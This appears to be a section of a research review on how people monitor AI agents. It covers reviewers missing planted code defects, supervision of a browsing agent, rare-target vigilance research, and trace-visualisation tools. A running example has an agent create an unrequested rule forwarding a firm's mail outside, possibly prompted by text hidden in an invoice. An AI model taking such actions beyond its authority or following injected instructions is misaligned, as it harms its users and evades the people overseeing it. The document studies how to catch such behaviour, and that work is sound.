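More than half of the failures came from general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In the task about charges, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this. A test with a charge of 50 and a refund of 50 would, because the balance should be zero and the faulty code gives 50.

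To think of that test, a participant had to reread the requirements and look for any that nobody had tested. One participant did this in another task, noticing that the supplied example didn't check whether the code treated uppercase and lowercase letters alike. They tested it, and the code failed. Others left this work to the agent too. One asked it to write the tests and then ran them, which can help only if the person understands what the tests leave out.

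In the five cases of unrecognised evidence, participants had the faulty output on their screens and still accepted the code. Showing every reviewer the right evidence would therefore not prevent every miss.

Four participants recognised a defect but could not fix it, so the figure of 28 slightly understates how many people noticed. Adding those four gives at most 32 of 71, or 45%.

### Confidence, time and skill

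Participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements, and chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures (79%). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect than when they had not (4.30 against 4.12 in the first three tasks, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the last three), so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the defect has been resolved.

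Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful. Of the sixteen participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had checked more thoroughly in the task where they succeeded. But the ratings were useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves highly were not more thorough than people who gave themselves low ratings.

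The clearest difference between successful and unsuccessful attempts was time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of the extra time went to repairing the defect and testing the repair, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes would have turned failures into successes. Successful participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking but doesn't prove either. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict who would succeed.

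Programming skill seems to have helped. The six beginners resolved 16.7% of their silent defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39.1% and the seven advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups were small, and participants rated their own skill, so the overall trend matters more than the exact figures. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents were not measurably better at spotting faults in it.

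Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had done, and in later tasks they resolved 18 of 35. More of their checks addressed the actual requirements, though they did not check more often. It is unclear from the study whether the improvement came from the feedback or from practice on the first three tasks.

### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

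Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Dissanayake and colleagues take this to mean that a failure makes people more careful, but that the effect can wear off after a single success. They call the evidence suggestive because the second group had only six people.

The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure. If the extra care had simply worn off, one would expect them to return to about that rate, not to fall to 9%. Chance could account for much of the drop, since an exact 95% interval for 1 of 11 runs from 0.2% to 41%, even ignoring that the 11 tasks came from only six people. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The published numbers are also slightly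 inconsistent. The study reports an overall rate of 40% for silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13, and one extra success matters in a group of 11.

Still, a recent failure may put people on guard. One participant described being suspicious of later output after seeing an obvious error. How long this suspicion lasts is unknown.

### What the planted defects leave uncertain

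The 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. There were six, and the success rates ranged from 8% to 75%.

| Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended | 1 of 12 |
| Dropped people from a class list if they also attended another class | 3 of 12 |
| Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 |
| Kept a person's first listed request instead of their earliest | 5 of 11 |
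| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels in the final step | 6 of 12 |
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

Testing only defects like the first would have suggested that people miss almost everything, while testing only defects like the last would have suggested that they catch most things. Nobody knows where the mistakes that agents make by themselves fall in this range. Natural faults were much harder than planted ones for the automated methods described earlier, but these experiments did not test whether the same is true for people.

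Faults were also unusually common, with the agent's first attempt wrong in two thirds of the tasks. After seeing their results, one participant concluded that there "might be a trap in the questions". People who expect traps probably look harder than they would at work. But another participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were high. The experiment can't show which of these effects was stronger.

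The study's published results also do not include how often participants thought correct code was faulty, although a third of the tasks contained correct code. Without this false-alarm rate, it is unclear how well participants could tell correct code from faulty code.

### Watching an agent live

All the silent defects were still there for people to inspect at their own pace. Somebody who watches an agent at work has to keep up with it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on websites with deceptive designs, which try to manipulate visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. (The lead author is Jingyu Tang. Ningzhi Tang led the study of coding sessions.)

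The researchers built 16 websites, each with a single deceptive design, such as an already ticked box that consents to data sharing or an extra item that appears in the shopping cart. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, on the other eight. To supervise, they watched a recording of Operator with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting it play on, or object by skipping the task. The researchers did not tell them the study was about deception.

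Tang and colleagues' table shows that people who supervised Operator avoided the deception more often in 10 of the 16 tasks, did equally well in four where everybody had avoided it anyway, and did worse in two. Tang and colleagues report that supervision improved avoidance in 14 tasks, four more than the table shows. The average rose from 72% to about 85%. Roughly 11 people did each task in each condition, so the result for any single task is uncertain.

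It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the human supervisors. In an earlier part of the study, Operator did all 16 tasks without a supervisor. It avoided the deception in 11 and stopped to ask the user in the other five, so those five are the best test of human judgement.

| Deceptive design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked consent box | 33.3% | 80.0% |
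| Confusingly worded consent | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors did better in four of the five, but in two they still failed most of the time. Many people thought registration was normal and saw no reason to object.

Participants usually stepped in when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They often stopped the task at that point without having identified the deceptive design. This explains why they avoided more deceptions when supervising Operator than when working alone, but were less aware of them. They reported noticing none in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone.

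Eight participants described switching between the plan and the actions, and they often missed an action because the screen had already changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Four admitted looking only at the product it selected, and two admitted looking only at the tab it had opened. One said they "did not even see" the alternatives.

Everyone watched the same recorded run, but using a recording also made supervision less realistic. Participants could not take over the browser, and the personal details on the sites were fictional. People might have watched more closely if real money or data had been at stake.

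### Live or later review?

None of these studies compared live and later review on the same runs. The success rates of the two shouldn't be compared, because declining to share data is quite different from finding a fault in a program.

The main advantage of live review is that a user can stop an action before it does harm. If the office manager had been watching the invoice run, they could have stopped the agent before it created the forwarding rule. A reviewer could still find the rule the next day, but by then it might have sent a day's mail to a stranger. Live viewers may also notice things that are hard to see in the final answer, such as the assumption about residents at the aquarium. However, they have to be looking in the right place when the problem appears.

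People who review a trace afterwards have more time to go back over a step, compare it with the instruction and test the result. Those who found silent defects spent a lot of time reviewing. But many people who review afterwards look mainly at the result, and a trace is harder to follow once they have lost track. One Magentic-UI participant said it was hard to go back if they did not check immediately or missed the point.

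A third possibility is for the agent to pause at certain steps. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm steps along the way rather than only at the end. One reason to confirm earlier is that an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. People may prefer a method without catching more errors, but some evidence suggests that pauses attract attention. People supervising Operator almost always examined its actions when it explicitly asked for confirmation. The developers in the survey were less attentive to such requests, perhaps because they saw so many.

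This suggests pausing the agent for only a few actions, especially those that are hard to undo or give somebody lasting access, and reviewing the rest afterwards. It is a reasonable guess from separate pieces of evidence, but none of these experiments tested it.

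## Why do attentive reviewers miss rare events?

Participants in the programming experiment resolved 39% of the silent defects, and they usually had something to find. Someone who checks a reliable agent may read hundreds of correct runs for each faulty one. Research on similar work by radar operators, airport screeners and radiologists describes three problems: attention declines during long monitoring sessions, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they check a machine less once it has proved reliable.

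### Long watches

In 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. His clock test, published in 1948, imitated a radar display. People watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

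The decline seems to depend on how rarely targets appear. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* compared two versions of a monitoring task, one with 16 targets in each 110-second block and one with two. When targets were frequent, the miss rate fell from 29% in the first block to about 17%. When they were rare, it rose from 40% to 76% by the last block. The 76% is a rough estimate because it rests on so few targets per block, but the miss rates in the two versions clearly moved in opposite directions.

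This research applies most directly to people who watch an agent live. In vigilance experiments the signal is brief, and anyone who looks away misses it, much as people supervising Operator missed actions when the screen changed. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray image, by contrast, stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A stored log also stays available, so its reader can take a break without losing any of it. But people also miss rare targets in images that stay in view.

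### Rare targets

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) simulated luggage screening by asking people to look for tools in pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. When the share of pictures containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Experts doing their real jobs have the same problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, so half the cases they saw were cancers. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily work than in the session. The images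 were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But cancer's frequency wasn't the only difference, because people tend to look harder when they know they are taking a test.

One type of target can be far rarer than targets in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players were probably also less familiar with the rarest items. A reviewer who has seen many miscopied figures but never a mailbox rule that forwards everything to a stranger would likewise be less familiar with the rule.

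Rarity doesn't always make people miss more targets. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy. Some agent faults may also be obvious enough that rarity doesn't increase misses, provided the reviewer reads the line containing the fault.

### How rarity raises the threshold

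A reviewer can miss more faults without becoming any worse at telling faulty runs from sound ones. Suppose we could score how suspicious each run looks to the reviewer. Faulty runs would score higher on average, but scores would vary within both groups, so some sound runs would look more suspicious than some faulty ones.

Two quantities, sensitivity and the threshold, then determine the reviewer's errors. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The larger d′ is, the more easily the reviewer can tell the groups apart. The threshold is the score at which the reviewer flags a run, and it is neutral when it lies halfway between the two averages.

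Set the average for sound runs at 0 and assume that both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

miss rate = Φ(threshold − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(threshold)

Take d′ = 2.5, which puts the neutral threshold at 1.25, and 1,000 runs of which 10 contain a fault.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Faults missed (of 10) | Sound runs flagged (of 990) |
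|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (neutral) | 10.6% | 10.6% | 1.1 | 105 |
| 2.00 (raised by 0.75) | 30.9% | 2.3% | 3.1 | 23 |
| 3.09 (fewest errors in total) | 72% | 0.1% | 7.2 | 1 |

Sensitivity is 2.5 in every row. The reviewer in the second row wants more evidence before raising an alarm. They miss two more faults but raise 82 fewer false alarms, so they make 80 fewer mistakes overall. The reviewer in the last row makes the fewest total mistakes but misses most of the faults.

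Whether a higher threshold is sensible therefore depends on how bad a miss is. At this base rate, the neutral threshold is best if one miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, and the threshold of 2.00 is best if a miss is as bad as about 15. Fifteen might be about right for a bug in a prototype, but it is surely too low for a rule that leaks all of a firm's mail. Reviewers may set their threshold by how many faults they have seen lately and ignore how much harm the next one could do.

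The numbers in the table are invented, but real searchers seem to behave like this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a condition where 1% to 30% of cases contained a target and a condition where about half did. Rarity raised the threshold by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. These standard deviations measure how much people differ, so the 1.80 can't be compared with the 0.75 in the example. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

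A higher threshold may not account for every miss, because people also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which searchers looked at fewer objects and said "absent" faster when targets were rare. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention. However, Caruso and colleagues found no consistent fall in sensitivity as targets became rarer. One would expect a fall if lapses of attention were the main cause everywhere, since distracted searchers are worse at telling whether a target is present. But a reviewer could easily do both, skimming a long log and then requiring strong evidence before reporting anything they notice.

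### Machines that are usually right

A machine's good record gives log reviewers another reason to relax. Dissanayake and colleagues summarise decades of research on this. In the 1980s, Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation": when a machine takes over routine work, people are left to supervise it but lose the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later researchers found that people become complacent about reliable automation and monitor it less, and that they often accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves.

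Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and several described this happening to them. One had checked the system's work at first but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. One participant, however, knew they were not checking, rather than having drifted into it, and called it a problem of discipline.

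Some developers also seem to read permission requests less carefully over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that infers what a user wants from past approvals, because a long series of approvals may show only that the user was tired or in a hurry.

A more reliable agent can leave fewer faults undetected even if its reviewer misses a larger share of them. Suppose an agent improves from 50 faults per 1,000 runs to 10, and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 11% to 31% as a result. The number of missed faults still falls, from about 5.5 to about 3. The bigger worry is that the user stops opening the log, because then all ten faults go undetected, nearly twice as many as before the agent improved.

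### Remedies from other fields

Mackworth found that a telephone call could restore a watchkeeper's declining performance. *The vigilance decrement* describes another early experiment, in which people responded more and more slowly over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption at 40 minutes. Breaks are easy to add, but they address fatigue and don't change how rare the target is. A radiologist sees very few cancers even when well rested.

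**Known targets.** Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to slow down and mixing in more common targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one method worked. Searchers did short bursts in which targets were common and the experimenters told them whether each answer was right, then returned to long stretches with rare targets and no feedback. They found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In the table above, this would be like moving from the second row back to the first, which catches two more faults but adds 82 false alarms.

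Scattering a few known targets through the normal work seems less promising. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. When Evans and colleagues slipped 50 cancers into a clinic's cases, radiologists still missed many of them, though the researchers had deliberately kept the cancers sparse. A few planted faults may be useful for measuring reviewers' performance but not for improving it.

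**Feedback.** In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, telling people after each case whether they were right made the rise in the threshold larger. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing there, so people learn to expect nothing. Misleading feedback can have the opposite effect. In one experiment, searchers found more targets after researchers falsely told them that they had missed some. In another, exaggerated reports of missed cancers made people too ready to see cancer. An employer probably couldn't mislead its reviewers for long, and doing so would still cause extra false alarms.

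Two people who read the same case separately can catch each other's misses. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* mentions a laboratory mammogram task in which double reading reduced misses. If two reviewers each miss 31% of faults, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 10% of faults. Together they would wrongly flag about 45 of the 990 sound runs. This is better than one reviewer would do with a neutral threshold, but it takes twice the reading time. The real gain would be smaller, because a fault that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the next. The pairs in Wolfe's project worked together on the same search, which may be why they did no better than individuals.

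The experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding some targets more than others helped people find rare ones, though rarity affected their performance more than reward did. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* found that, across six experiments, showing searchers where they had already looked did almost nothing to help. One experiment found a benefit, but a near-exact repeat did not. A display that marks which log entries a reviewer has opened might therefore help little too, although none of these experiments involved reading logs.

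### Do these effects apply to agent logs?

Network security analysts are probably the closest comparison to people who review agent logs. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes their work as monotonous and requiring attention for long periods. They investigate alerts one at a time, and most of the alerts are false. But most of the experiments above used pictures, and reviewing a log differs from searching a picture in some ways that would make misses more likely and others that would make them less likely.

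In most of these experiments, people knew what they were looking for, whereas a log reviewer is looking for anything the user didn't want, and broad targets are harder to find. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects and for anything in a category. When the category targets were the rarer kind, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the particular objects. The difference disappeared when category targets were four times as common as the others. Faults in an agent's log are usually both rare and loosely defined, so reviewers may be especially likely to miss them.

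Reading a log for its meaning, however, is more like judging items one at a time than scanning a picture, and rarity has a less consistent effect on such judgements. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on matching faces, spotting road hazards and identifying diseased blood cells in which rarity made people more reluctant to report a target only when they received feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widened a category to include milder cases as it became rarer. A reviewer who rarely learns whether their decisions were right might do the same and start flagging harmless steps.

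It is unclear how much feedback log reviewers get. Nobody tells the office manager in the invoice run whether they were right to accept it. But if they accept fifty runs and notice no problems afterward, they may treat that as fifty confirmations, even though a silent defect would look the same. If so, their threshold should rise, as it does in the experiments with feedback, though this is an inference.

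The studies of people using agents provide only indirect support. Developers say they grow less careful, and Dissanayake and colleagues report a small, uncertain result that a single correct task can undo the caution that follows a failure. Neither study varied how often the agent went wrong, so neither can show whether rarity itself causes misses. A direct test would give two groups the same faulty runs, mixed with an equal number of sound runs for the first group and fifty times as many for the second. If rarity affects log reviewers as it affects radiologists, the second group would miss more of the faults, and the 39% from the programming experiment would be too optimistic for everyday work.

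Reviewers could try to avoid the problem by deciding in advance what an agent may do, while they are paying attention. In Yan's experiment on supervising agents, some participants wrote standing rules about which consequences to allow. These rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to an automated model. Most of the rules participants chose were set to "ask", which returned the decision to them when they were busiest.

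## How can a trace be drawn so that an odd action stands out?

Someone who reads hundreds of similar lines can easily miss the odd one, so it helps to make it look different by showing parts of the log as colours, positions and sizes. Most people can spot one red square among fifty grey ones at a glance, but they have to read through fifty lines of text to find one unusual word. The advantage disappears if thirty of the squares are red, because the reviewer then has to check them one by one.

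A drawing can also fit a whole run on one screen and let the reviewer choose where to look. In *The Eyes Have It*, Shneiderman (1996) gave designers this rule: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." For an agent's log, that could mean showing every step as a small mark, filtering for steps that changed something, and then opening the original entry for one of them. Shneiderman called the rule only a starting point, but access to details matters a great deal here because a drawing leaves out most of the text. *Command line or pretty lines?* (2007) compared a text tool with a visual one for detecting network intrusions and found that the text tool gave people better control over the details.

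There are seven common ways to draw a run.

| Display | What each mark stands for | What the layout tells the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological list | One log entry | The order of the steps |
| Nested tree | One span | Indentation shows which larger span contains it |
| Timeline | One step | Position shows when it happened, and length or colour can show its duration or type |
| Action graph | One action | Arrows show which earlier results it used |
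| Resource and permission map | One file, account or setting | Groups and labels show how sensitive it is and what the agent did to it |
| Plan comparison | One planned step | Matching actions sit beside it, and the rest sit apart |
| Aligned runs | One step that may occur in several runs | Size or position shows how many runs contain it |

### Lists, trees and timelines

A chronological list leaves out less than other ways of drawing a trace. In the invoice run, the forwarding rule is on line 9 of 10, where the office manager would probably see it. In a longer run, it would be easier to miss among 300 lines formatted the same way.

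Lists are also bad at showing which steps are related. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may reuse a result from many steps earlier, while neighbouring steps may be unrelated. The miscopied amount in the invoice run is only two lines below the invoice it came from. In a longer run, the two could be several screens apart, and few reviewers would scroll back to compare them.

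A nested tree makes a long run shorter by letting the reviewer close a branch and see only its title. If the software groups the invoice run by purpose and closes every branch, the manager might see this:

- Read invoices (5 actions)
- Calculate total (1 action)
- Email accountant (3 actions)
- Final answer

The closed tree hides the forwarding rule inside "Email accountant" because the agent created the rule in the mail system just after sending the email. That title gives the manager no reason to open the branch. The skipped invoice is even harder to notice because the invoice branch shows five actions and the folder holds five invoices, but one of those actions was listing the folder. A closed tree is more useful for finding loops, since a branch with 40 actions stands out beside branches with three.

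A timeline that shows duration as length would draw the manager's eye to the 50-second scan instead of the forwarding rule. If each of the other nine steps took one second, the scan would fill about 85% of the timeline's width and the rule less than 2%. If colour showed which tool the agent used, the rule would also have the same colour as the harmless email beside it. This kind of timeline is good for finding delays and bursts of activity, but many dangerous actions are quick.

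Agent ATO, Kawamoto and colleagues' timeline tool for coding agents, avoids the problem by drawing one small rectangle per interaction, in order. Four more rows repeat the sequence, each colouring one kind of activity (blue for finding files, green for reading, red for writing and yellow for running programs) and leaving the rest grey. If an agent edits a program and never tests it, the reviewer sees red rectangles with no yellow ones after them. Pointing at a rectangle also highlights all others with the same label, which makes repeated searches easy to see.

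However, Agent ATO also groups some actions. It draws each interaction, which is one model response plus all the tool calls it triggers, as one rectangle with one label. If an agent sent an email and created a forwarding rule in the same response, both would share one rectangle and label.

### Graphs of actions

An action graph shows how information moved through a run. AgentSeer, by Wicaksono and colleagues, draws two graphs side by side. The nodes in one are actions, such as model responses, tool calls or messages to other agents, and the nodes in the other are components, which are agents, tools or memory stores. When the reviewer clicks an action, AgentSeer highlights the components involved and opens the full input and output in a side panel.

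A longer paper on the system, *Mind the Gap* (2025), lists the log fields behind the component nodes. These fields include each agent's name, standing instructions and tools, each tool's name and description, and the text held in memory. A reviewer could notice from this graph that an agent had called a tool it did not need. But the forwarding rule might still be hard to see, because the agent could have used the same mail tool to send the email and create the rule.

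Wicaksono and colleagues demonstrated AgentSeer on a team of six agents that analyse an online shop's sales. For their safety evaluation, they attached malicious instructions to each action, ran it again and checked whether the agent complied. That test measures how easily somebody could attack the agents, not whether a person looking at the graphs would notice an attack or a mistake.

A graph needs arrows, and most logs don't record which earlier result a step used. AgentTrails reconstructs them. It collects identifying strings from each result, such as file names and web addresses, and applies this rule:

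draw an arrow from result *j* to step *i* if *j* came first and keys(*j*) ∩ arguments(*i*) ≠ ∅

AgentTrails records an exact link between two steps only when at least one identifying string from the earlier step's result reappears in the agent's input to the later step. Other shared values are weaker evidence, so AgentTrails stores them as possible links and has a language model review them. The person reviewing the trace can distinguish exact links, possible links and links the model edited.

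Linking matching values could expose the copying mistake in the invoice run. The invoices for 1,200, 840 and 660 would have possible links to the calculation, because the same amounts appear in the calculator. Invoice three would have no link, because it is for 2,460 and the agent typed 2,640. The forwarding rule might also have no link, if its outside address appears in no earlier result. If the address came from text hidden in an invoice, an arrow would lead back to that invoice, which would be even more useful to know.

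A missing arrow is only a hint, since agents often reword or recalculate what they read. The language model might also add the "obvious" link from the third invoice to the calculation, which would remove the clue. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 true links in ten runs by hand to test how well AgentTrails finds them, but so far they report only that the early results are promising.

Wu and colleagues' main evidence is a set of worked examples. In one, an agent calculated a property of a hypothetical hydrogen atom, and the related calls were scattered among many others in its log. The graph showed that several constants went into one intermediate value, which was then used in two further calculations. The graph helps someone check how the agent reached an answer, but they did not test whether reviewers find more faults with it. It would also not reveal the unstated assumption in the invoice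 run, because the arrows would be the same whether or not the amounts included tax.

### Maps of what the agent touched

*What Did It Actually Do?* (Peng and Li, 2026) starts from interviews with 16 people about OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run commands, manage files and send messages on its owner's computer. Participants were often unsure what the agent had changed, and many doubted that uninstalling it would undo the changes. They wanted to be able to check afterwards what it had done, as well as get more warnings beforehand. One asked for "a summary of what is still there now".

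Peng and Li then designed a display called AgentTrace. It organises a run around actions, the resources they touched, the authority the agent had, what triggered each action and what remained afterwards. These become five linked views:

- **Task timeline:** steps in order, with related operations grouped under a title.
- **Resource touch map:** files, accounts, settings and contacts, grouped by type or sensitivity.
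- **Permission history:** the tool and account used for each major step, and whether the user approved it.
- **Action provenance inspector:** the likely trigger for a step, such as the user's instruction, a web page or a tool's output.
- **Persistent change summary:** whatever outlasts the task, such as installed software or a scheduled job.

A simple map of the invoice run could combine three of these views.

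| Resource | What the agent did | Authority | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| March invoices | Listed the folder and opened four files | Access to the firm's files | Nothing |
| Address book | Searched for the accountant | Access to the mailbox | Nothing |
| Outgoing mail | Sent the total to the accountant | Access to the mailbox, and the manager's request | One sent message |
| Mailbox rules | Created a rule that forwards all mail outside the firm | Access to the mailbox, but no request or approval | An active rule |

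The forwarding rule now stands out because it has its own row, it is the only change to a setting, and the manager did not ask for it. The wrong total is invisible because the map shows that the agent opened the invoices but not what it did with the numbers. The map also omits the fifth invoice, unless the designer includes files that the agent could have opened but did not.

Such a map needs more information than many logs contain. Under OpenTelemetry's default settings, for example, the last row would lack the outside address. Peng and Li assume that the log also records changes to files and settings, the user's approvals and the trigger for each action. AgentTrace is a mockup that displays prepared examples, so nobody has shown that software could fill in all five views from an ordinary log.

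### What the AgentTrace evaluation measured

Peng and Li tested the mockup with 12 people, who reviewed three finished tasks. In one, an agent got a Python project running but also changed settings outside the project. In another, it installed a third-party add-on, and in the third it left a program running in the background. Each participant saw every task both in AgentTrace and in a baseline display that combined a chat-style summary with a simplified text log. The order varied between participants.

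| Measure | Baseline | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Planted risky actions found (of 5) | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning a clean-up (of 4) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety (of 7) | 3.1 | 5.4 |

With the baseline, participants often noticed installed software but missed changed settings and programs left running. They said the timeline and the summary of lasting changes helped them notice such things. Some found the provenance inspector harder to understand because they could not easily distinguish what the user had asked for from what the agent had decided on its own.

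These are large improvements for such a small study, but the comparison favoured AgentTrace. The planted actions were mostly of kinds that its views highlight, such as lasting changes to a computer. AgentTrace might have given no improvement for an error such as a miscopied figure. The baseline was a simplified log, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from AgentTrace's layout and how much from the extra information it showed.

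Participants saw each task twice, once in each display, so those who found a risky action the first time could remember it the second time. Varying the order gave both displays this advantage, which may have made the difference between them look smaller than it was.

Peng and Li's most serious omission is the number of false alarms. A participant who called every action risky would have found all five planted ones. They also report that "calibrated trust" rose from 3.3 to 5.2 out of 7, but participants were rating their own judgement. Measuring calibration would require checking whether participants trusted the sound actions more than the faulty ones.

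### Comparison with a plan or with other runs

Developers sometimes read an agent's plan and assume that the agent followed it. A plan comparison lets them check by placing each action beside the planned step it carries out. Suppose the agent in the invoice run had planned to open every invoice, add up the totals, find the accountant's address and send the email. The forwarding rule would match none of these steps and sit in a separate column. The missing fifth invoice would also be visible if the display listed the five files separately. If the display treated "open every invoice" as a single item, it might mark that item as done.

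A plan gives the reviewer a record of what should have happened, which the log lacks. But the plan can be wrong too. This one doesn't say whether to include tax, so comparing the log with it would not reveal that the agent had made that choice. If the agent writes the plan, it might include the forwarding rule as a step, and creating the rule would then match the plan. A person or program also has to decide when each step is complete. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' trial displays took this information, mistakes included, from the agent's trace.

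Other runs of the same task can also show what usually happens. AgentTrails combines several runs in one graph by matching steps with similar roles, even if they come in a different order. It compares each pair of steps on features such as the tool, the inputs and outputs, and the neighbouring steps, and takes a weighted average of the similarity scores. It then merges steps that score as similar into one node. Wu and colleagues say that the weights still need proper tuning.

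In one example, a graph combined the three highest-scoring runs of a gene-analysis task. It showed that the best run took a direct path through the data, while the other two made extra calls off that path. Such detours may be harmless.

The size of a node shows how often its step occurred. This suits someone who wants to learn the usual way of doing a task, but a forwarding rule that appears in one run out of twenty would be among the smallest nodes on the screen. Reviewers can also fade or remove rare nodes to tidy the graph, which could hide the rule. Enlarging rare nodes would make more sense for finding unexpected activity, but a fault common to all the runs, such as always including tax, would still be hidden.

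Some graphs also use information that a reviewer wouldn't have at the time. *TraceGraph* (2026) assigns roles to parts of its graph based partly on which runs succeeded, and warns readers not to treat these roles as predictions. Two annotators from the project checked whether the graphs were interpretable, which is weak evidence of how well an ordinary user would understand them.

### How a summary buries a single step

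Shortening a long run always leaves something out, and this can hide the step that matters. *AgentLens* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), an early system for displaying agents' behaviour, shows in detail how this happens. Lu, Pan and colleagues built it to study a simulated town of 25 agents that planned their days, remembered events and talked to each other.

AgentLens draws each agent as a coloured curve. Time runs from left to right, and height shows where in the town the agent is. When agents talk, AgentLens moves their curves closer together and shades the space between them. Clicking a point opens a second view with the agent's tasks and individual operations, and a third view replays that moment on a map of the town.

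Writing every event on the curves would make them unreadable, so AgentLens summarises each curve in three stages. First, a language model briefly describes what the agent is doing at each moment. Another model then turns each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that similar meanings get similar lists. Finally, a program cuts the curve where it detects a change in meaning. Each segment takes its label from its first moment.

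To decide where to cut, the program measures how mixed a stretch of time is. For a stretch of *n* moments, the formula that Lu and colleagues use reduces to

mixture = *n* × (1 − average similarity)

The average covers every pair of moments, including each moment paired with itself. The program then calculates how much a cut would reduce the mixture:

gain = mixture of the whole − mixture of the first part − mixture of the second part

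In an invented example with 100 moments, unrelated activities have a similarity of 0 and identical ones a similarity of 1. If an agent reads for 50 moments and then writes for 50, the whole stretch has a mixture of 50 and each half has a mixture of 0, so a cut in the middle gains 50. If the agent instead writes for 99 moments and does something unrelated in one, the whole stretch has a mixture of 1.98 and the half with the odd moment has 1.96. The same cut then gains only 0.02, so the lasting change of activity scores 2,500 times as high as the single odd step.

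Lu and colleagues intended this. When they plotted one agent's morning, they saw brief peaks where the agent had formed a memory or noticed an object. They treat these peaks as minor parts of a longer activity because the peaks have no lasting effect on what the agent does next. But an agent can create a forwarding rule in one step, and the rule has a lasting effect on the mailbox even if it doesn't change the agent's later behaviour.

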